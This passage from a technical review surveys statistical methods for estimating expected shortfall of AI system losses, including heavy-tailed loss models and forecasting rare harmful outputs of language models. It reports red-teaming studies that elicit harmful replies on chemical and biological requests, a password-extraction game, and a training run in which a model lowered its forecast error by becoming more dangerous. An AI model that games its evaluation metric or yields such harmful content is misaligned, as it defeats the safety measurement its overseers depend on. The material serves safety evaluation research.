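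The average ES on the held-out prompts stayed within the target in every setting. Chen and colleagues also tried two more conservative margins. The first limits the error equally at all values of the loss, much as Thomas and Learned-Miller do, and the second, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter in the tails. Both also met the targets, but they left ES further below the target than necessary and required more responses per prompt. The difference grew with β. With 6,000 calibration prompts and β = 0.9, the first margin gives the maximum possible score a weight of about 17.5%, which is much of the reason it is so conservative.

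These results support the method for moderately rare harms. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the tail contains 600 cases at β = 0.9 but would contain only six at β = 0.999, too few to trust a normal approximation. The results are also averages over repeated random splits (15 for the main method), so they don't show how often an individual split missed its target, which is what the 95% guarantee concerns.

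### Qualifying an agent for deployment

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula as part of a test that an AI agent must pass before a company deploys it. In the paper's framework, READY, the evaluator uses one set of cases to look for the cheapest policy of human review that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. The evaluator then freezes that policy and tests it on another set.

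When some failures are much worse than others, the evaluator can add a limit on ES. READY estimates ES on the held-out cases with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and bootstraps an upper confidence bound. The policy passes only if this bound is within the limit. The evaluator must fix the loss function, the ES level, the limit and the confidence level before seeing the held-out results. If several cases come from the same patient or customer, the bootstrap must resample them together.

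Chatrath and colleagues warn that these estimates can be weak when few cases fall in the tail. They require evaluators to report how many cases contributed to the estimate. If the bound is too imprecise, evaluators must return "insufficient evidence" rather than relax the limit.

That verdict would apply early, as their own case study shows. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent answers a question about a patient's care from the medical record. They set a reliability target but no ES target. One system's estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the 76% target, but it still failed to qualify because the lower confidence bound was only 72.5%.

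A limit on ES would be far harder to check with the same data. The worst 1% amounts to 7.5 of the 750 cases, and to fewer than four in the held-out half. A severe failure that happens once in 1,000 cases would be missing from 69% of held-out sets of that size, and the bootstrap bound would then not reflect it. Before granting a pass, the evaluator should therefore also require a minimum number of tail cases and a defensible cap on the losses that the test was too small to find, even if the bound looks precise.

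## Heavy tails: when one loss decides the estimate

The standard errors in the last section depend on losses having a finite variance. When the tail index a is small enough, the variance is infinite, and a single enormous loss can largely determine the estimate.

### ES as a multiple of VaR

Suppose losses follow an exact power law, P(L > x) = (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest loss. Setting this probability equal to 1 − u gives the VaR at level u, which is m(1 − u)^(−1/a). ES is the average of these values over all levels from β to 1:

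ES = (1 / (1 − β)) · ∫ m(1 − u)^(−1/a) du = m(1 − β)^(−1/a) / (1 − 1/a) = VaR · a/(a − 1).

The level β cancels out of the ratio, so ES is the same multiple of VaR however far into the tail an operator looks. Only losses beyond VaR need to follow the power law.

| Tail | ES / VaR | Share of ES from the worst 1 in 10,000 tasks | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.14 | 13% | 4 times as much |
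| a = 2.5 | 1.67 | 25% | 4 times |
| a = 1.5 | 3 | 46% | 8 times |
| a = 1.2 | 6 | 68% | 64 times |
| a = 1.1 | 11 | 81% | about 2,000 times |
| a = 1 or less | infinite | undefined | no amount is enough |

The third column and the ratio for the exponential tail use β = 0.999. A log of 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1 in 10,000 losses. At a = 1.1, those losses make up four-fifths of ES.

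### Infinite variance

The mean of a nonnegative loss is the area under the curve P(L > x). For a power law with tail exponent a, that area is finite only if a is above 1. The variance depends on the area under x · P(L > x), which is finite only if a is above 2.

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, ES exists but estimates converge to it slowly. The largest of n losses is typically about n^(1/a) times the smallest. It contributes about n^(1/a) / n to the average, so the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/a)) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). At a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, and halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times the data. At a = 1.2 the exponent is −1/6, and halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times the data. An operator with 10,000 tasks would then need 640,000 to halve the error and about 41 million to halve it again.

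The standard error formula does not reveal this problem. It always returns a number because any finite log has a finite sample variance, but when *a* is below 2, that variance tends to rise as the log grows.

### Infinite mean

At a = 1 or below, ES is infinite at every level. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula still returns a finite number for any log, because every logged loss is finite, but that number mostly reflects the size of the log and isn't an estimate of anything. At a = 0.7, the typical figure grows like n^(0.43), so an operator who logged a million tasks would report an ES about seven times as high as one who logged 10,000 tasks from the same agent. Simulating more tasks from a fitted model doesn't help. Brunner, Piacenza and colleagues show in *Fat tails, expected shortfall and the Monte Carlo method* that simulated estimates of ES can converge extremely badly when tails are heavy.

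Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with an infinite mean often fit observed losses better than the alternatives, even though there is only so much money in the world. Such models are also easy to produce. For example, if U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean.

With these tails, spreading risk can also make very large losses more likely. Suppose an operator splits the work between two independent agents, each with losses proportional to its share. Halving an agent's share divides its chance of a very large loss by 2^a, but two agents could now cause one. The chance of a very large total loss is therefore multiplied by about 2^(1 − a). At a = 1.5 it falls by 29%, and at a = 0.7 it rises by 23%. Chen and Wang report a stronger result for exact power laws with a at or below 1, where splitting the work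 never lowers the chance that the total loss exceeds any given amount. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raised the same concerns about diversification in banks' models. ES is still subadditive here, but only trivially, because both sides of the inequality are infinite.

VaR remains finite, and so does Range VaR, which averages VaR between two levels, such as 0.99 and 0.9999. Chen and Wang recommend measures of this kind when an infinite mean is possible. Range VaR has a serious drawback for safety work because it leaves out the worst cases, which are the usual reason for choosing ES over VaR.

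### Discarding the largest losses

One repair is to leave out losses that are implausibly large for the amount of data collected so far. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, assume that the operator knows a power p between 1 and 2 and a bound u such that E[|L|^p] < u. Their estimator ignores the i-th loss if it exceeds

(u · i / log(1/δ))^(1/p),

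where δ is a small probability of error chosen in advance. The limit rises with i, so the estimator discards less as data accumulate.

For p below 2, they prove that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most

8 · exp(−c · n · ((1 − β)ε)^(p/(p − 1))),

where c depends on the distribution. The chance of a large error therefore falls exponentially with n. Its typical size still shrinks only like n^(−(1 − 1/p)), and p has to be below a, so truncation doesn't escape the slow rates in the table. The bound also gets worse quickly as the tail narrows. At p = 1.5, going from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% takes 1,000 times the data for the same guarantee.

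The estimator would discard the $50,000 loss in the invented log of 1,000 agent tasks. The log's average of L^1.5 is about 11,300, so suppose the operator correctly sets u = 12,000, with p = 1.5 and δ = 0.05. The limit reaches only about $25,000 by the thousandth task, so the estimator would discard the loss wherever it occurred, and estimated ES at β = 0.99 would drop from $5,450 to about $450. In a longer log, the estimator would start to accept $50,000 losses at around the 2,800th task. Robust regression involves the same tradeoff, and here too the estimator treats the disaster as an outlier while the log is short.

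The operator must also know u in advance. They can't establish it from a log, because one loss larger than any recorded so far could make the average of L^p many times larger.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Another repair uses the moderately large losses to estimate how the tail continues. Choose a high cutoff t and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

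P(L − t > y | L > t) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive the tail is a power law with index a = 1/ξ. The choice of curve has a theoretical basis, because generalised Pareto distributions are the only possible limits for the excess as the cutoff rises. If a share s of all losses exceed the cutoff, and the tail 1 − β is no wider than s, then

VaR = t + (σ/ξ) · [((1 − β)/s)^(−ξ) − 1],

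ES = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − t)) / (1 − ξ).

The 1 − ξ in the denominator is what makes the method fragile. Take a cutoff of $1,000 that 1% of tasks exceed, a scale of $600 and β = 0.999:

| Shape ξ | Tail index | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | $3,270 | $5,780 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | $3,980 | $9,950 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $4,980 | $23,900 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | $5,630 | $53,300 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | $6,000 | $113,000 |
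| 1 | 1 | $6,400 | infinite |

VaR less than doubles between the first row and the last. With 10,000 tasks, 100 exceed the cutoff, and the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√100. If the fitted value is 0.8, a 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.15. With the scale held at $600, ES ranges from about $6,500 to infinity over that interval.

The Hill estimator is a simpler way to find the tail index. It averages the logarithms of the k largest losses, subtracts the logarithm of the smallest of the k, and takes the reciprocal. The operator has to choose k, usually by looking for a range of values over which the estimate is stable, but Chen and Wang warn that some data have no such range. A common check on generalised Pareto fits is to plot the average excess against the cutoff and look for a straight line. Chen and Wang also point out that this check stops working when the mean is infinite.

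Laidi, Rassoul and Ould Rouis (2020), in *Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation*, tested an older method that uses the Hill estimate to replace the top k losses with a fitted power law. They simulated losses with a = 1.5, which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. For one distribution, the true ES at β = 0.95 was 22.0, but the older method averaged 16.1 with 250 observations and 17.2 with 2,000. For another distribution with the same tail index, it averaged 24.1 against a true value of 21.9. Their own correction was closer in both cases, averaging 22.8 and 23.2 with 250 observations. However, the root-mean-square errors they report are almost identical to the average errors. That would mean the estimates barely varied between samples, which is implausible for tails this heavy, so the reported root-mean-square errors are a poor guide to how far off a single estimate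 could be.

An operator can also use a fitted curve to calculate an ES for the worst one task in a billion. According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), N observations can't generally support an ES for tail probabilities below some constant divided by N if the operator assumes only a power law with a finite mean. This limit is a best case because it assumes the power law holds.

### Putting a cap on the loss

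*Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) starts from the fact that a bank cannot lose more than its whole value. Because losses have a finite cap H, their true mean is finite, even if the logged losses appear to come from a distribution with an infinite mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to epidemics, with the world's population as the cap.

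The method, which Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, had set out earlier, stretches the losses so that the cap moves to infinity. If the smallest possible loss is zero, the transformation is

Z = −H · log(1 − L/H).

The transformation hardly changes a loss of 1% of the cap H, but it raises a loss of half the cap to 0.69H and makes a loss equal to the cap infinite. The analyst fits a heavy tail to the transformed loss Z, then reverses the transformation to get a finite ES for the original loss L.

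The answer can depend heavily on the cap. Suppose VaR is $10,000, the tail beyond it is a power law, and any loss that would exceed the cap counts as equal to it:

| Cap | ES at a = 1.5 | ES at a = 1 | ES at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $28,000 | $56,000 | $109,000 |
| $100 million | $29,800 | $102,000 | $505,000 |
| $10 billion | $30,000 | $148,000 | $2.1 million |
| None | $30,000 | infinite | infinite |

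A rough guess at the cap is good enough when a = 1.5, but when a = 0.7, every hundredfold increase in the cap multiplies ES by more than four.

The ES also depends on the shape of the tail near the cap. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that Cirillo and Taleb's transformation imposes an arbitrary shape there, and that countless other choices would each give a different mean. With a = 0.7 and a cap of $100 million, the ES is $505,000 if larger losses are counted as equal to the cap, about $450,000 with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, and about $347,000 if the power law is cut off sharply at the cap. These differences are small compared with the effect of not knowing the cap.

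A company's value is a reasonable cap on what its owners can lose, but not on the harm to everyone else. For an AI agent that could damage a hospital or a power grid, ES for the operator's own losses might be finite and well defined while any estimate of ES for the total harm remained a guess.

### Severity data from AI systems

These repairs matter only if AI losses have heavy tails, and there is little direct evidence either way. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models AI subscriptions as a form of insurance, says there are too few AI catastrophes on record to estimate how extreme losses cluster, and concludes that a model can be calibrated only from analogies such as cloud outages.

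The closest thing to a fitted severity distribution comes from test answers rather than incidents. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models, and other language models scored the errors from 0 to 4. A stretched exponential was the best fit for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and a plain exponential for four. A pure power law was the best fit for none. Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed in the loose sense that the tail falls off more slowly than an exponential would. Wang also acknowledges that a scale that stops at 4 can't show how the tail behaves at extreme severities.

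Wang summarises each model's tail by a slope b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were wrong equally often, but by this fit, with each extra point the number of errors fell to 22% of its previous value for DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 8% for Ministral-14B. This is good evidence that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are.

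But it doesn't give the tail index of the losses. Earthquake magnitude is a logarithm of size, so when frequency falls exponentially with magnitude, it follows a power law in size. If each point on Wang's scale meant ten times the loss, and the pattern continued past the top score, b would be the tail index. The models' values of b run from 0.57 to 1.31, so some would have an infinite ES. If each point meant only twice the loss, the tail index would run from 1.9 to 4.4 and every ES would be finite. We can't tell from the scores which conversion is right.

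Wang also tested whether small errors could predict severe ones, by fitting b to errors on easy questions and extrapolating to severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. Errors were more severe overall on hard questions, and this increase could not be predicted from the easy ones. An operator who extrapolates from routine tasks to difficult ones could underestimate severe errors in the same way.

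### Fitted tails in neighbouring fields

Data from other kinds of losses are more alarming. Chen and Wang collect these estimates of the tail index:

| Losses | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7–1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |

The estimated tail index was below 1 for six of the eight lines of operational losses, but significantly below 1 for only two. Returns on financial assets, by contrast, typically have a finite mean and variance.

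The most relevant new data are on cyber events that hit several organisations at once, since a fault in a widely used AI model could spread in a similar way. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify more than 150 such events from insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. The fitted tail index was 0.74, which implies an infinite mean. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that figure across their resampled fits was 621 years.

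Henderson and colleagues measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because insured losses are a distorted record of the full cost. The tail index for dollars could therefore differ. A power law passed their test of fit, but a lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff fit slightly better, though not significantly. Both alternatives have a finite mean, so whether ES is finite depends on a choice between curves that can't be distinguished with the data. Henderson and colleagues suggest that people's reactions are one reason to expect a lighter tail. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached shut down their computers.

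Thefts from cryptocurrency systems provide actual dollar figures. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses studied, and the fitted power-law exponent is about 1.33. If that is the tail index, ES is about four times VaR. If it is the exponent of the density, as in Henderson and colleagues' notation, the tail index is 0.33 and ES is infinite. The paper cites a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the power law, but in the usual goodness-of-fit test a value that small is evidence against it. The exponent therefore deserves little weight, although the data clearly show that losses are concentrated.

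### The insurers' argument

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tails of AI losses are thickening, though only Trout endorses every claim in the report. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of them have a stake in the matter, since an insurer gains if customers believe that AI risk is serious but insurable.

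By their index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. On severity, they give examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits followed. They also note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of companies at once.

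Shared providers are a good reason to expect large joint losses, but the series of examples is much weaker evidence. The number of incidents in Trout and colleagues' own index roughly quadrupled in those two years. With four times as many losses, the largest is typically 4^(1/a) times as large, so at a = 1.5 the record would rise about 2.5-fold even if the distribution stayed the same. Several of the examples are also unresolved lawsuits, not measured losses. Trout and colleagues fit no distribution, and say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers do little to control the worst risks.

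### Heavy tails by assumption

Other work uses a model to produce heavy tails. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses mathematically how abrupt jumps in an AI system's behaviour can accompany heavy-tailed outcomes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on conventional machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution. Experts may choose both the probability and the shape ξ, which can be updated if real data arrive. Until then, the model's ES is calculated from their opinions.

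*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that the size of one catastrophe can determine ES even without a power law. Suppose a catastrophe of size M happens with probability p, and every other loss is smaller than M. Then ES equals M at every level where 1 − β is at most p. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the slope of F for thresholds c between the largest ordinary loss and M is 1 − p/(1 − β), which is zero or negative at these levels. F is therefore minimized at c = M, where it equals M.

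The invented log illustrates the theorem. One task in 1,000 lost $50,000, so ES at β = 0.999 is $50,000. At lower levels, a rare catastrophe adds much less to ES, and at the levels where ES equals M, ES is just the figure for M that someone put into the model.

Nagaraj and Lee's model suggests a problem with estimating p from past incidents. In their model, attackers who want money tend to choose small, separate targets, because attacking a shared system costs more and makes them easier to identify. Attackers who want disruption target the shared system. Past incidents come mostly from attackers who want money, so a tail fitted to those incidents will understate the danger from attackers who want disruption. Collecting more incidents of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the bias comes from attackers' incentives and not from a small sample.

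This is plausible for deliberate attacks, but it doesn't directly apply to accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong database. It also rests on a model whose numbers are all illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem. They recommend stress tests that use imposed scenarios instead of models fitted to past data, much as Srivastava does when there is no defensible loss distribution. But such a test can't produce an expected shortfall without a value for p.

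## Estimating failures that never appeared in testing

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula can only average losses that are in the data. If an operator knew from another source how often an unseen failure happens and what it costs, including it in ES would be easy. When all of an agent's losses fit in the tail, ES is the mean loss divided by 1 − β, so for failures with probability p,

ES = p × mean severity / (1 − β).

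If the estimate of p is ten times too low, ES is ten times too low as well.

When a log also contains other losses, an unseen failure adds about p × (severity − VaR) / (1 − β) to the ES. Without its $50,000 loss, the invented log has an ES of $460 at β = 0.99. An operator who knew that one task in 1,000 loses $50,000 could add 0.001 × ($50,000 − $100) / 0.01 = $4,990 to get the correct ES of $5,450.

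Estimating p is the hard part. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that behaviour too unlikely to show up in testing will still occur once enough people use a model. A test can miss a failure for two reasons. First, language models generate text partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a safe reply may occasionally get a harmful one. Second, the test may not include the queries that cause the failure. Importance sampling helps with rare replies, and extrapolation is meant to account for rare queries.

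### The chance that one query causes a failure

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, with no attempt to trick them. They first took one reply per request, built from the model's most likely word at each step. They then drew 10,000 random replies per request, and an automatic judge looked for harmful ones:

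| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would have recorded a loss of zero for nearly all of these requests, even though many can produce a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a failure. The overall failure rate p is the average elicitation probability over all the requests a system receives. Even when no test reply fails, elicitation probabilities show which requests were most likely to produce a failure.

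### Extending a line through the highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability q of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high.
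4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, these values approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, and in its upper tail the logarithm of the share is almost exactly linear.

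Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-90 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-900 query. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries is about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. If the line had given 10^(−4.5) for the one-in-900 query, the forecast would have been 0.3%. Small differences among the ten highest scores can therefore change the forecast substantially.

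Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used four Anthropic models. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling replies. They then forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries.

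When forecasts were made from 900 test queries for 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes studied, 72% were that close and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the top ten scores is better, and it tends to overestimate, which is safer. But a developer who relied on one forecast would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating the worst query.

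In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. None of their deployments was more than three orders of magnitude larger than the test, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the deployment queries.

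### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into three parts.

The first part is noise, which arises because the highest test scores may be unusually high or low by chance. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how spread out the model's highest scores are. With the usual way of assigning a share to each score, noise makes the forecast too high on average.

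The second part of the error comes from curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the noise, but it can increase the error from curvature because the line must then fit a wider stretch of the tail.

The third part comes from kinds of input that are missing from the test, and it always pushes the forecast down. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in a hundred million is of a harmful kind. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. A generalised Pareto fit may handle curvature better, but it is also fitted without the missing prompts. Calibrating the forecast cannot fix the problem, because two tests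 may produce the same forecast when only one of the deployments contains the dangerous prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

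This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that the method's forecasts are always too low. These tests used only 44 prompts to make each forecast, far fewer than the 900 in the best-known result from Jones and colleagues, and the factors come from the deployment size that was worst for each model. On other scores from the same prompt source, such as reply length, the forecasts were mostly too high. With a similar offensive-word score and deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast for one small model was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An operator therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin, because the error may change direction.

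### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They make a forecast from the test set, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

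A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one early run, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

They tested it on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Some rare prompts had been optimised to extract the password, and about 87% of the test sets contained none of them. Training reduced the typical forecast error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the model became much safer as well as easier to forecast.

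The results on real prompts are weaker. In the first training runs on the toxic prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes the typical error about 1.8 times smaller. That improvement is useful, but it would not correct a forecast that is too low by a factor of 100.

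The remedy also requires a large set of training prompts that includes the rare dangerous kinds. It could help a developer who has such a set and expects to make many forecasts from small tests. It protects much less against kinds of failure nobody has thought of, and an operator who only rents access to a model usually cannot retrain it this way.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures common during testing and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws replies from a second model, the sampling model, which misbehaves more often than the target model. Each reply x gets the weight

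w(x) = (probability of x under the target) / (probability of x under the sampling model).

Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of harm for that query is the average of w(x)h(x) over k replies. This estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling model can produce every harmful reply that the target can.

Suppose the target gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the sampling model does so half the time. If the sampling model makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, each one has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 replies from the sampling model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the target's true rate. Drawing 500 replies from the target itself would produce no harmful reply 95% of the time.

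The variance of the estimate is

(E[w(x)h(x)] − q²) / k,

where the expectation is over replies from the target and q is the true probability of harm. Small weights on harmful replies make the variance small. In the example, the standard error is about 4.5% of the true value, and getting the same precision from the target alone would take five million replies.

Real sampling models perform much worse, because they make some harmful replies far more likely than others. Suppose the target also gives a second kind of harmful reply once in 20,000 times, but the sampling model gives it only once in 100,000, so its weight is 5. A run of 500 replies would miss this kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate would leave out a third of the true probability. In the few runs that included it, the estimate would be more than 60 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every one is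 too low, and the calculated standard error doesn't reflect the missing replies. The log that lacks its $50,000 loss has the same problem.

The ideal sampling model would produce only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the target model, but building it would require already knowing the failure rate it is meant to estimate. Angell and colleagues approximate it by altering the target to produce harmful replies more often, then blending the altered version with the original to keep the sampling model close to the target. They choose the blend that should give the estimate the lowest variance.

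Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 replies. The reduction in replies was largest when failures were rarest. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions.

The brute-force estimates used 10,000 replies per query, which limits the comparison. A query whose true probability of a harmful reply is 10⁻⁴ produces none in 37% of such runs. Angell and colleagues left out queries with a brute-force estimate of zero, so the remaining estimates for queries at that probability would be about 58% too high on average. They also report some estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which brute force could not realistically check.

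The method faces further obstacles with deployed agents. It requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They suggest extending the method to conversations by multiplying the importance weights from each turn, but over a long task even small differences between the two models could compound into extreme importance weights. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

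### The same request in other words

A precise estimate of the risk from one query may be a poor guide to the risk from similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to elicit one. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average probability would be at least 0.7%, and a test of the original wording alone would miss nearly all of the risk.

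Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works for new kinds of requests, where extrapolation is most likely to fail.

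### Methods that do without a sampling model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They start many replies at once, pause them at intervals, and use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished replies are most likely to end in a failure. They copy those replies and drop some of the others. The copies split the original's probability weight equally, so ten copies of a reply with a weight of 1/1,000 each have a weight of 1/10,000. Poor judgements about which replies are likely to fail make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. The replies remain usable if the definition of failure changes, so a tester could estimate the probability of reaching several levels of severity from one run.

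Searching for rare inputs is harder. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in very small models. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that caused the event and returned an estimate of zero, which would remove the failure from ES. An alternative that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats those parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but the method that overestimates scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. That heavier penalty is probably appropriate for a safety limit on ES.

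The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the model, without finding an input that causes one. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. The probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent but 1% if they are always active together, so the estimate depends on how the features are related. When the center published the proposal, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

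### From a probability to expected shortfall

Worst-query risk cannot replace p in the formula for ES. Consider two systems that each receive 100,000 equally common queries, where every failure costs $1 million:

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Failure rate p | ES at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at 50%, the rest at zero | 50% | 0.0005% | $500 |
| Every query at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | $100,000 |

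The first system's worst-query risk is 500 times the second's, but its ES is only 1/200 of the second's. Worst-query risk is useful for judging whether a determined attacker could find a reliable way to cause harm, while ES depends on how often harm happens across all use.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of n deployment queries produces the failure, which is more closely related to p. When this probability is small, it is about n times p, so overestimating or underestimating it by some factor misestimates p by about the same factor. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. If the true ES were $100,000, an error of that size would put the estimate at about $5,000 or $2 million.

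In Srivastava's terms, these estimates cover the probability of failure but not the probability of harm given failure or the severity of that harm. Angell and colleagues count a reply as harmful or not, so an answer that nobody uses and one that leads to a disaster could get the same verdict from the judge. Multiplying p by the average loss from known failures would underestimate the expected loss if the unseen failures are worse.

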